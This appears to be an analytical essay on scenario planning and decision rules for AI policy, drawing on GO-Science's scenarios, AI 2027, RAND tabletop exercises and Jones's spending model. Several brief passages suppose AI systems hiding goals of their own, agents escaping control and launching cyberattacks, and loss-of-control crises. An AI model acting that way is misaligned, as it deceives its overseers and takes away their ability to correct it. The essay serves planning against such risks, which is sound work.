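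| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A scenario needs to specify more than how capable AI becomes. AI progress slows in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, but in Slow Burn defences generally keep pace with attacks, whereas in Open Frontier anyone can download a highly capable model, and criminals and hostile states run cyber campaigns that last for weeks. A cyber-defence agency that planned to relax if progress slowed would be right to do so in Slow Burn but badly wrong in Open Frontier.

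### What the omissions cost

GO-Science gives no likelihoods for its five scenarios, partly because it considers this kind of uncertainty impossible to resolve by calculating probabilities. The scenarios also overlap, and the real future could mix elements of several or pass from one into another, so their probabilities need not add up to 100 per cent.

The drawback is that users will supply their own likelihoods, often without noticing. In three of the five scenarios, AI can automate most of a remote worker's tasks by 2030, which roughly amounts to AGI. Someone who gives all five equal weight has in effect put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 60 per cent. The average of the three invented forecasts in the previous section was 28 per cent by the end of 2029. A planner can avoid this by assigning probabilities to the three broad courses behind the scenarios (progress slows, continues or takes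 off) and using the scenarios to explore what each might involve.

GO-Science also leaves out any response by the British government. This is reasonable, because nobody can test a policy against a future in which ministers have already solved the problem, but it makes the scenarios less realistic. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches recession levels and only half of the people AI replaces find new work. A real government would respond, and might make the situation better or worse. Users who want a realistic picture have to add that response themselves.

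The exclusion is also incomplete. Augmented Growth relies on safety standards agreed among allies, including the members of Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which Britain belongs. Britain therefore probably has to help bring the scenario about, which an official would miss if they read it as what happens when Britain does nothing.

### Forks and single stories

*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, sorts its scenarios by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones control advanced AI. It has five main scenarios, each with two endings.

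To arrive at this grid, the Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors and cut them to nine that were as independent of one another as possible. It dropped job losses, for instance, because they follow largely from how autonomous AI becomes. The nine yes-or-no factors give 512 combinations, which the team filtered and grouped into about ten storylines.

The double endings are the most useful feature. In the Plateau scenario, the leading AI company bets its future on a 2027 training run five times larger than that of any public model. In one ending the run yields little, investors pull out, and cheap, modest AI spreads through daily life. In the other the run succeeds and rivals copy the breakthrough. One of them publishes a comparable model, and by the end of the year outsiders have removed its safeguards, which sets off a wave of automated hacking. The two endings are identical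 up to the middle of 2027, so a planner can ask which precautions would be worth having before anyone knows how the run turned out, with better cyber defence an obvious candidate.

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, is a single detailed story with specific dates, and it branches only near the end. It follows the pattern of Kokotajlo's 2021 piece *What 2026 looks like*, which gave the Centre for Future Generations early ideas about what to track, such as the supply of computing power and competition between organisations.

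Writing a scenario as a story with dates forces the writer to explain how each step leads to the next, and readers can spot a missing step more easily in a story than in a table of scores. They can also compare the story with events, as Mowshowitz did with METR's estimate for Anthropic. They can't do this with a scenario that describes 2030 but skips the years before it.

A policy that works well in a single story may fail in every other scenario. The GO-Science design is the better starting point for a government department choosing between policies. The forked version helps a planner find turning points, and the single story is best for rehearsing one dangerous course in detail, such as a year in which AI takes over most AI research.

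### How many scenarios, and how far ahead

According to Wilkinson and Kupers, Shell's planners at first wrote six or seven scenarios at a time, which was too many to use. By the mid-1970s three were common, but managers tended to pick the middle one as their best guess. From 1989 the planners usually wrote two.

Readers of AI scenarios can still settle on the middle one. Korinek calls the 20-year scenario the baseline, which encourages readers to treat it as the forecast. GO-Science has five scenarios but only three courses of capability, and in the middle course present trends continue. That course has two very different scenarios, which helps because a reader who settles on "progress continues" must still choose between a boom with stable employment and mass displacement. It doesn't help a reader who never looks at the Take-Off scenario. A simple rule for planning meetings is to discuss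 the extremes first and the middle last.

A team that writes only two scenarios may end up with one good future and one bad one. Wilkinson and Kupers call this a trap, since managers learn little from a perfect future and avoid thinking about a terrible one. For most planning teams, four or five scenarios is a reasonable compromise, as long as each includes both good and bad outcomes.

The right horizon depends on the decision. In 1973 Shell added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the oil disruption came five or 15 years later than expected. Wack explains that a new facility took roughly five years to bring into service and 15 to pay off. Although Shell did not believe in either delay, it used them to measure regret, meaning how much worse off it would be if it prepared for a crisis that came late. Someone planning for AI can do the same with a late-arrival scenario, basing the length of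 the delay on the life of the investment.

By this standard, the GO-Science scenarios end too soon for some users, because they stop at 2030. In the earlier example, a transparency law followed by a binding rule took four years. If a government had started when GO-Science published its update in June 2026, the rule would have arrived in mid-2030, leaving almost no time in the scenario to see whether it worked. GO-Science adds a short outlook to 2040 for each scenario, but warns that outcomes become much less certain over that period. Scenario writers probably can't do better than give detail for the first few years and a rough sketch after that, since a precise account of the decade after Take-Off would be mostly invention.

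### Including futures that go well

Writers on AI risk have described many catastrophes and comparatively few ways of avoiding them. Convergence Analysis calls these ways "theories of victory" and argues that it is easier to design a strategy for reaching a particular outcome than for avoiding a long list of them. A theory of victory should be plausible, suggest what to do, and hold up over time.

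The third requirement rules out some futures that look safe. If the chance of an existential catastrophe stayed at 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one within a century would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. For a scenario to count as a success in the long run, the annual risk therefore has to keep falling rather than stay low but constant.

A favourable scenario also needs to explain what causes its good outcomes. GO-Science added Augmented Growth in 2026 to balance risks and opportunities. The scenario scores high on security because dangerous incidents spurred technical work on safety and brought allies together. A planner can work backwards from that outcome, a method called backcasting, and ask what would have to be in place by 2028 for those incidents to lead to cooperation rather than blame.

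### Why a detailed story seems too likely

A scenario needs detail to be memorable, and detail makes it less probable. The rule, which Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call perhaps the simplest law of probability, is that

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Two events cannot be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. People often judge otherwise when the combination makes a better story, an error called the conjunction fallacy. In one experiment, forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in diplomatic relations than a separate group gave to the break alone. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* explains that adding detail can make an event "seem more plausible" even though it makes the event less probable.

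Reading about Poland could have reminded the forecasters of a cause that the other group had overlooked, which would be a sensible reason to raise the estimate for a break in relations. Scenarios can help in the same way. A story about stolen AI models may rightly persuade a minister that theft is more likely than it seemed, but the particular theft in the story is still less likely than theft in general.

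An example with invented figures shows how quickly the probability falls. Each figure is the chance of a step, given that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step in the story | Chance of this step | Chance of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over most AI research by 2029 | 50% | 50% |
| The United States leads China by less than a year | 60% | 30% |
| Washington takes control of the leading laboratories | 40% | 12% |
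| The best system hides goals of its own | 30% | 3.6% |

Each step in the story is plausible, but the whole story has less than a 4 per cent chance of happening, so a reader who finds it convincing may greatly overestimate its probability. But the story's low probability is no reason to dismiss the danger, because hidden goals could also appear if the American lead were larger or Washington stayed out. The other futures in which AI takes over most AI research have a combined probability of 38 per cent. If the chance of hidden goals in those futures is 20 per cent, they add 7.6 percentage points, for a total of about 11 per cent. The danger is then three times as likely as the story, so the planner should prepare for hidden goals in general rather than for this one route to them.

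Wack used the same arithmetic. Many Shell managers assumed that oil supply would keep up with demand, so the 1972 set included what the team called the "three-miracles" scenario, which described what this would take. First, exploration would have to succeed in every region at once, and exploration staff gave a 30 per cent chance of finding enough oil in any one region. For three independent regions, for example, the chance would be 0.3³, or under 3 per cent. Second, producers would have to sell as much as their customers wanted. Third, nothing could go wrong anywhere, because there would be no spare capacity.

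Planners can test any comfortable assumption about AI, such as the belief that there is plenty of time, by listing everything that would have to hold for it to be true and estimating the chance that all of it holds. It is just as fair to test a story of imminent catastrophe this way.

### Assumptions that every scenario shares

Scenarios can differ in many details and still share an assumption that turns out to be false. The easiest way to check for this is to take the factors two at a time and look for combinations that appear in none of the scenarios.

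In the GO-Science table, every scenario that scores at least 3 for capability scores at least 4 for adoption, so there is none in which AI can do most remote work but organisations barely use it. People who expect a long gap between invention and use predict something close to that, and GO-Science concedes that high capability could coexist with low adoption. The first set of scenarios included this combination. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report HTML (Annex C)* gives Unpredictable Advanced AI the maximum score for capability and only 2 for use. The update dropped the combination when it merged that scenario into Take-Off, where adoption is rapid.

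Take-Off is the only scenario with the highest capability score, and it also has the lowest scores for security and cooperation. If a policy fails in Take-Off, someone using the scenarios cannot tell whether the cause was the speed of progress, the hidden goals of the AI systems or the race between countries. Adding a scenario with equally fast progress but controllable systems would separate these explanations.

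The scenarios also have similar timing. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows only after 2028, and in Take-Off, AI overtakes experts from 2029. People using the set would therefore not consider a slowdown or a take-off in 2027.

The Centre for Future Generations deliberately excluded futures in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It considered these futures less relevant to policy, but did not think they were unlikely. As a result, a ban on such models will look good in every scenario that includes them, because the futures in which a ban would do more harm than good are missing. The team also ruled out scenarios with an arms race but no AI that automates AI research. This seems too strict, since governments can race towards a breakthrough that they expect but haven't yet seen.

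Adapting a set of scenarios for one department can introduce another shared assumption. GO-Science describes how the Department of Health and Social Care assumed high AI capability and used only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. This let it concentrate on how the health service would deploy and govern advanced AI. But it did not have to test its plans against a future in which the promised tools disappoint, a possibility that matters to a hospital deciding how many radiologists to train.

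Agreement between different sets of scenarios is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people contributed to them. Kokotajlo and a colleague from the AI Futures Project advised the Centre for Future Generations, which also used *AI 2027*'s estimates of computing power as an upper limit. Two of the Centre's other advisers later contributed to the GO-Science update. When the first British set came out, the Centre took its similar method as support for their own. The similarity is reasonable support for the method, but it doesn't show that the two teams have different blind spots.

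### Sets that age before publication

The Government Office for Science did the expert interviews and desk research for *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) between April and September 2023. The report is dated January 2024, but the government did not publish it until April 2025, about 19 months after the research ended. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, AI's time horizon would have grown between six- and sevenfold in that period. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, it would have grown nearly fortyfold.

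The update came out more promptly, but it is already becoming outdated. In its middle scenario, AI in 2030 completes tasks that would take an experienced person a month or more. If the pace that METR reported in November holds, time horizons will reach a working month before the end of 2027, so the scenario already looks slow for software. GO-Science could still be right about ordinary office work, because a time horizon is the length of task that AI completes only half the time, measured on tasks with checkable answers.

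Scenarios can go out of date even when they are written quickly. The Centre for Future Generations worked on its scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025 and found that one or two months could change the outlook substantially. Competitive Chinese models appeared while it was drafting, so it wrote a new ending in which more countries and companies take part in an AI take-off. Its outside experts had no structured opportunity to comment on the late changes.

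Some parts of a scenario set go out of date faster than others. GO-Science's main uncertainties changed little from 2023 to 2026, but it had to rewrite all the evidence and every narrative. A team can therefore release the uncertainties, the scores and a one-paragraph summary of each scenario within weeks, so that departments can start work. It can add the full narratives later, even if they take a year.

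## Testing policies against every scenario

A planner can test each policy against every scenario to see where it fails. No policy is likely to be best in every scenario, so the planner also needs a rule for choosing between a policy that does very well in a few and one that does tolerably in most. People argue mostly about the rule, but finding the failures is often more useful, because a planner who knows why a policy fails can usually improve it.

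### Robust decision making

Robust decision making is a method for finding policies that do acceptably well in many futures, without first settling how likely each future is. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, set it out for decisions whose effects last for decades, and the test of the Californian water plan described earlier used the same approach. It has five steps:

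1. List the options, the uncertain facts that could affect them, and the measures of success that different people care about.
2. Build a model that connects these, and run each option through many futures, from hundreds to millions.
3. Take the most promising option and search for futures in which it does badly.
4. Change the option so that it copes with those futures, or think of a new one, and go back to step 2.
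5. When time or ideas run out, work out how likely the remaining failures would have to be before another option became the better choice.

A policy does "badly" here if it has high regret, meaning that it does much worse than the best option for the same future. A policy that ends in disaster has zero regret if every other policy would have ended in the same disaster.

Lempert and colleagues tried the method on a century of economic growth and pollution, comparing policies to speed up the fall in pollution per unit of economic output. They judged the results by four measures, because people disagree about whether to count the whole world or only rich countries, and whether to count the environment as well as income and health.

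They began with 16 policies that fixed the extra effort in advance. One of them, Slight Speed-Up, raised the rate of improvement by one percentage point everywhere. It did well in all three sustainability scenarios written by another research group, and turned the worst of these, Barbarization, into an acceptable future. Anyone who tested it against only those three scenarios would have adopted it. But it failed catastrophically when the assumptions behind Barbarization changed only slightly. A much bigger effort wasted money in futures where the problem would largely have been solved anyway. All 16 policies failed badly in a wide range of futures by at least one measure.

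The team then replaced fixed effort with an emissions target, so that governments would do more if pollution grew faster. This worked better, but it failed when cutting pollution in poor countries cost several times as much as in the past. The next version, Safety Valve, kept the target but relaxed it whenever the annual cost passed 1 per cent of economic output.

Safety Valve had high regret in 51 of 2,278 futures. In the worst of them, pollution grew unchecked and caused waves of epidemics. Lempert and colleagues did not try to estimate the probability of these failures. They found the policy that did best in the 51 futures and calculated that switching to it would be worthwhile only if each of the 51 was nearly ten times as likely as each of the others. Their combined probability would then be a little under 19 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent if all the futures were equally likely.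 A minister who doesn't know the exact probability may still be able to judge whether it is that high.

Climate researchers still use the method. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies it to several models of the climate and the economy at once, without giving each model a probability. As the title indicates, the robust policy cuts emissions faster, so a robust option is not always a mild compromise.

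### Waiting, standing by or acting now

Suppose a government is deciding how to prepare for AI that may put many people out of work. It can wait, build a standby income-support system, or start a full programme now. The standby system would have a list of who would qualify, a way to pay them and a law ready to pass, but would make no payments yet. The table gives invented losses, in arbitrary units, for each option at three speeds of AI progress, with regrets in brackets.

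| Option | Slow | Continued | Fast | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 12 (2) | 100 (80) | 100 | 80 |
| Standby system | 5 (5) | 10 (0) | 40 (20) | 40 | 20 |
| Full programme now | 30 (30) | 15 (5) | 20 (0) | 30 | 30 |

If L(a, s) is the loss from option *a* in scenario *s*, the regret is

R(a, s) = L(a, s) − the smallest loss that any option has in *s*

With slow progress, the smallest loss is 0, so the regrets equal the losses. With continued progress, the smallest loss is 10 and the regrets are 2, 0 and 5. With fast progress, the smallest loss is 20 and the regrets are 80, 20 and 0.

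Under minimax loss, the government chooses the option with the smallest worst-case loss, which is the full programme, at 30. Under minimax regret, it compares worst-case regrets instead and chooses the standby system, at 20.

The two rules give different answers because minimax loss counts the standby system's entire loss of 40 in the fast future, while minimax regret counts only the 20 that could have been avoided. Even the full programme would lose 20 in that future.

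Minimax loss makes sense if a loss of 35 would bankrupt the government. Otherwise it is often too conservative. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) makes the same point about its use in climate economics. Here, minimax loss would commit the government to the full programme even if the chance of fast progress were one in a million. Minimax regret suits officials who expect to face an inquiry, because an inquiry compares what they did with what they could have done.

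The third rule, expected loss, picks the option with the lowest probability-weighted average loss. Let *p* be the chance of fast progress, and suppose slow and continued progress are equally likely.

| Option | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Wait | 6(1 − *p*) + 100*p* = 6 + 94*p* |
| Standby system | 7.5(1 − *p*) + 40*p* = 7.5 + 32.5*p* |
| Full programme now | 22.5(1 − *p*) + 20*p* = 22.5 − 2.5*p* |

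The standby system beats waiting if the chance of fast progress, *p*, is above about 2.4 per cent (61.5*p* > 1.5). It beats the full programme if *p* is below about 43 per cent (35*p* < 15). Ministers who put the chance at 5, 15 and 40 per cent can therefore all vote for the standby system without agreeing on how likely fast progress is.

Suppose fast progress means AGI by the end of 2029. The three invented forecasts from earlier for that outcome were 5, 20 and 60 per cent. The first two fall inside the range, as do the results of all three ways of pooling the forecasts. Only the forecaster at 60 per cent would start the full programme now.

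The equal split between slow and continued progress is another guess, but between about 8 and 20 per cent the standby system is best whatever the split. It would be best from about 8 to 56 per cent if the rest of the probability all belonged to slow progress, and from 0 to 20 per cent if it all belonged to continued progress.

### Testing the losses and improving the option

The losses are as uncertain as the probabilities, and the most important is the standby system's loss of 40 in the fast future. That figure holds only if the system works when the government switches it on. If payments started late and the loss were 70, the regret would be 50, and minimax regret would favour the full programme. Under expected loss, the standby system would be best only if the probability of the fast future were between about 5 and 23 per cent. The government would learn more from finding out whether it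 could pay people on time than from commissioning another forecast.

It could also improve the option. Suppose a yearly drill, with real payments to a small group, adds 1 to the loss under slow or continued progress but cuts the loss under fast progress from 40 to 28. The losses are then 6, 11 and 28, and the largest regret is 8. The system with drills is now the best choice under both minimax rules. It also has the lowest expected loss when the chance of fast progress is between about 8 and 64 per cent, so the forecaster who puts that chance at 60 per cent would choose it too. The forecaster at 5 per cent would still prefer to skip the drills, but only by a small margin. Improving the option has nearly settled the dispute, which arguing about decision rules probably would not have done.

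Minimax regret is risky as a mechanical rule because adding an option that nobody wants can change the answer. Suppose someone adds an emergency takeover of the AI companies to the original table, with losses of 60, 50 and 5. Its largest regret is 60, so the government would never choose it. But the smallest loss in the fast future is now 5 instead of 20, which raises the standby system's regret there from 20 to 35. The full programme's largest regret is still 30, so the rule now selects it. A minister who wanted the full programme could get it by adding an unrealistic proposal to the list.

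Lempert and colleagues mention other defects that the statistician L. J. Savage found in the rule. When a group uses it, a view held by one person counts as much as a view held by a thousand, and a very unlikely catastrophe can determine which policy is chosen. They therefore look for low regret across a wide range of futures rather than just the smallest maximum regret.

### Rating what a government can do

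A government could develop dozens of capabilities for AI emergencies, and nobody can estimate the loss from lacking each one. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) borrow an approach from defence planning. They ask what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises, rather than which crisis is most likely.

A risk register ranks threats by likelihood and impact, but a government can rank a threat correctly and still prepare for the wrong form of it. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's register from 2008 to 2020. Officials were right to rank a pandemic high, but their preparations did not allow for people who spread a disease without having symptoms, as many did with COVID-19.

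The ranking is a problem for AI because the assessment behind Britain's register leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those that officials expect less than once in 100,000 years. It also treats AI as a long-running pressure rather than a possible cause of sudden emergencies. The register could therefore omit an AI crisis because it is hard to predict, even if it would be very harmful.

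Mengesha and colleagues considered four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and biological and cyber threats involving AI. For each kind, they chose three yes-or-no questions and looked for a scenario to match each of the eight combinations of answers. For loss of control, the questions were whether access to the AI was concentrated, whether the harm was tangible, and whether AI had begun to improve itself. Choosing the questions openly makes it easier to see when a set of scenarios is lopsided. Twelve of the 15 national planning scenarios that the United States once used were about terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities drawn from them.

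The team then took each capability, such as cutting off a deployed AI system, and put it through three yes-or-no tests, or gates, in each scenario:

- whether the scenario creates a need for it
- whether a competent government could improvise it in time
- whether the response would fail without it

The raters also used separate three-point scales to score how well the capability would work and how much harm it would do. A single combined score could hide a highly effective measure's severe side effects.

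A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. It might favour capabilities that help in many scenarios without doing severe harm, or only those that would change the course of a crisis. It might also favour those with very low side effects, those with no substitute, or those that the worst cases require. Most of these rules produced a similar order of priorities, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. The exception was the rule that counts only capabilities that would change the course of a crisis, a standard that mobilising institutions met in 4 per cent of scenarios. Containing deployed AI systems met it in 32 per cent, more than any other capability.

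If this result held up, ministers could start on the shared priorities before agreeing how much risk to accept. The pilot is far too small to show that it does. The team supplied the ratings itself and covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice. All five rules also require a capability to be at least partly effective, so they would tend to produce similar priorities whatever the ratings were.

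In some loss-of-control scenarios, the response needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, and governments could improvise hardly any of them. This finding also needs a larger test. If it is right, a government that builds half of the capabilities may get much less than half of the protection.

### Writing the future in which a policy works

Some proposals sound good only because nobody has worked out their consequences. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends that anyone who proposes a policy write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, repeatedly asking what happens next and whether each actor is doing what best serves its own interests. The policy is probably flawed if nobody can write such a story, but it may be a bad policy even if someone can, since the story could be unlikely or the side effects severe.

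Retraining is an example. In earlier waves of automation, displaced workers moved into jobs that machines could not do. In a scenario where AI can do all knowledge work, office workers might move into manual jobs, but the writer has to say how many such jobs there are and how soon AI researchers will automate them too, neither of which can be inferred from the earlier waves.

Legal liability, which makes developers pay for the harm they cause, does badly in a different way. Suppose an American company is using an AI system that it does not fully trust to speed up its own research, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. A liability law does little to change the company's choice between stopping, which would lose it the lead, and continuing, which may lose it control of the system. The AI Futures Project accepts that liability could help if the main danger were criminals misusing AI, because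 courts would still exist to enforce the law. The disagreement is then about which future is more plausible.

The authors also found a fault in their plan. They wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before AI became a superhuman programmer, but a dependable agreement would need methods of checking compliance that did not exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop those methods, and changed what they recommend doing now.

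The standby income-support system could go through the same check. In a hypothetical case, AI begins to replace large numbers of office workers in January. The official figures show it in April, ministers argue until June about whether it is an ordinary downturn, and the first payments go out in September. By then income tax receipts have fallen, just as the government has to fund the payments. Eight months without support could turn a loss of 40 into a loss of 70. Faster employment data and a reserve fund would both help, but neither appears in the table of losses.

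Writing a story can also make the writer more confident without clearing up their confusion about the parts the story skips. One reader of the post objected that governments often act out of a leader's ego or on a whim, so a story in which everyone follows their interests could be badly wrong. The method does allow for actors who behave foolishly, as long as the writer explains why.

### What tabletop exercises have found

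In a tabletop exercise, people play the officials, companies or governments in a crisis, and their reactions are harder to predict than those of characters in a story. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 such exercises. RAND's own series, Infinite Potential, has had 52 runs using nine AGI-related crises, with more than 1,400 player hours in all, according to RAND's Rich Girven.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs of a game in which participants played senior American security officials. They first faced a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in game time, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused it. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so they badly needed a quick way to find out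 who was responsible. They also wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure and a response plan written before the crisis.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escaped by accident and caused a pandemic, while several countries and groups raced to acquire similar weapons. Recommendations again depended on a few judgements, such as whether AI had transformed biological threats or only made existing ones worse, and whether to restrict AI models or go after particular groups. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

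*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a third exercise, in which the advice depended on how much time players thought they had, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain an advantage wanted an aggressive response that bypassed the government's normal procedures. Defining the term beforehand would be a very low-effort way to prepare.

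The exercises are good evidence about which facts and judgements would divide officials in a crisis, but weaker evidence about what a government should buy. Participants who have just spent two hours in a simulated catastrophe will naturally wish that somebody had prepared for it, and they don't have to pay for the preparations. Every run also assumes that the crisis happens. A useful addition would be an exercise in which the threat turns out to be a false alarm and the response does most of the damage.

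### Do the scenarios hide the probabilities?

A sceptic could argue that all these methods still rely on probabilities, because the choice of scenarios implies them. A planner who leaves out a future treats it as impossible, and one who includes five versions of it gives it extra weight. Mengesha and colleagues concede that without explicit weights, the make-up of their set "becomes the implicit weighting". When several scenarios fitted a combination of answers, they preferred the more severe one, and only about 14 per cent of their scenarios would fit Slow Burn, one of GO-Science's slow-progress futures. Their priorities may therefore suit fast progress better than slow.

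In the income-support example, giving the three scenarios equal weight produces average losses of about 37 for waiting, 18 for the standby system and 22 for the full programme. Splitting fast progress into two versions with the same losses, and giving all four scenarios equal weight, raises the standby system's average to about 24 and lowers the full programme's to 21. The government would then choose the full programme over the standby system, even though it had learned nothing new about AI.

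The minimax rules do not have this problem, since adding a second copy of a scenario does not change the largest loss or the largest regret. But their results depend heavily on whether the set includes an extreme scenario. If the set leaves out fast progress, the largest regret is 2 for waiting and 5 for the standby system, so a government using minimax regret would wait.

Lempert and colleagues would rather include a few impossible futures than leave out one that could matter, because people can remove the impossible ones later. That is sensible if someone does remove them, but under a strict minimax rule, a single absurd future left in the set could determine the policy. Removing futures also requires judging how likely they are. In the pollution study, the team sampled 5,000 futures but kept only 2,278, because it discarded those with implausible population figures for 2050.

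*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) points out that standard decision theory does not explain how to decide which scenarios are possible. It suggests grading how fully each scenario belongs in the set of possibilities, from 0 to 1, instead of simply including or excluding it. Unlike probabilities, the grades need not add up to 1, so raising one grade does not require lowering the others. The planner can then multiply each regret by its scenario's grade before applying minimax regret.

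In the income-support example, suppose slow and continued progress each have a grade of 1 and fast progress has a grade of *g*. The largest weighted regret is the greater of 80*g* and 2 for waiting, and the greater of 20*g* and 5 for the standby system. Waiting is the better choice only when 80*g* is less than 5, which means *g* is below one sixteenth. A planner who thinks fast progress is far-fetched but not absurd would still build the standby system. Dominitz and Manski leave to future research whether decision-makers find such grades useful. Officials who can't agree on a probability may find it no easier to agree on a grade.

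The sceptic is right that planners must eventually consider how likely each scenario is. Convergence Analysis makes the same point about AI strategy, arguing that if no plan works in every scenario, somebody has to judge which scenarios are more likely. But that judgement can come at the end, as it did with Safety Valve. Planners should also publish the list of futures they left out and check whether including any of them would change the choice.

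## How much to spend on reducing a catastrophic risk

Governments already use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths from car crashes and dirty air, and they can do the same for a catastrophe caused by AI. In the best-known attempt, the Stanford economist Charles Jones arrives at an average of about 8 per cent of GDP a year. That is too high for the risks he assumes, because his model leaves out most of the cost. The method can still justify spending far more than governments do now, but only if the spending reduces risk cheaply enough, and there is little evidence on whether it would.

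### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million, which is similar to the figure American agencies use.

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to estimate what people would pay to reduce their risk of death. Researchers can ask them, or observe what they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra they earn for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation's main estimate of the value of a statistical life for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

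*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over two decades, that is between 5 and 6 per cent of GDP a year. This is a ceiling, because it assumes that the money removes the whole risk. It also applies a value based on small risks to a much larger one, and many people who would pay $1,000 to avoid a risk of 1 in 10,000 could not pay $100,000 to avoid a risk of 1 in 100.

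Jones also compares AI with COVID-19. The United States lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP as people cut back their activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. At the same ratio, a 1 per cent risk would justify giving up about 13 per cent of one year's GDP, or 1.3 per cent a year for a decade. But Jones accepts that nobody has shown that 4 per cent was the right amount. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, adds that people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, and that a government paying for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. By contrast, a country that makes human extinction less likely also protects countries that paid nothing.

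### Jones's model

In the model, a typical person has an income of *y* and gives up *x* of it to reduce the risk. After *T* years there is a single chance of extinction, δ(*x*), which is lower the more people spend. Those who survive go on to enjoy the rest of their lives, worth *V*. The person chooses *x* to make this as large as possible:

u(*y* − *x*) + (1 − δ(*x*))β*V*

Here u is the satisfaction that people get from consumption, and β is a discount on the future. Future generations count for nothing in the main version. The risk falls with spending along a curve:

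δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*x*)

Jones approximates the best share of GDP to spend each year, *s*, as

*s* ≈ WTP − 1/(ξ*T*), where WTP = φδ₀β*V*/u′(*y*)

WTP is willingness to pay, the value of removing all the risk that money can remove, measured in years of GDP. Income *y* is set to 1, and the other symbols are:

- δ₀, the risk of extinction if nobody spends anything (1 per cent in the baseline)
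- φ, the share of that risk that unlimited spending could remove (one half)
- ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that one whole year's GDP would eliminate (one half)
- *T*, the number of years before the danger arrives (10)
- α, the speed at which spending lowers the risk, equal to −*T* ln(1 − ξ), or roughly ξ*T*
- u′(*y*), the satisfaction from a little more consumption at today's income, which converts *V* into years of consumption

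A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have 30 left when the danger arrives, which lowers the value to $7.5 million, or about 120 years of consumption after discounting. Willingness to pay is therefore 0.5 × 0.01 × 120 = 0.6, or 60 per cent of a year's GDP. Subtracting the second term, 1/(0.5 × 10) = 0.2, leaves 0.4, or 40 per cent of GDP.

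The exact solution is 15.8 per cent of GDP. The approximation overshoots because it is valid only for small amounts. It replaces the curve with a straight line, which understates how quickly the returns fall, and it treats each dollar of lost consumption as equally painful. In the exact model, the first dollar buys about $4.20 worth of safety. At 15.8 per cent, the last dollar buys only $1.40 worth, and losing it hurts 1.4 times as much as losing the first because people are poorer, so they should stop there. At 40 per cent, the last dollar would buy about 26 cents' worth and hurt 2.8 times as much. Allowing for diminishing returns alone lowers the answer to about 21 per cent, and also allowing for the increasing pain of lost consumption lowers it to 15.8 per cent.

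### The simulations

Nobody knows the values of these quantities, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The main set of runs used risks from 0 to 2 per cent. A second set gave some weight to a future population the same size as the present one, and a third allowed risks of up to 10 per cent.

| Result | Main runs | Some weight on future people | Risk up to 10% |
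|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of GDP | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Runs with at least 1% of GDP | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |
| Runs with no spending | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |

The average of the 10 million answers may not be the best budget for a real government. In each run, the person choosing how much to spend knows the size of the risk and how much spending would reduce it, whereas a government has to choose one budget without knowing either.

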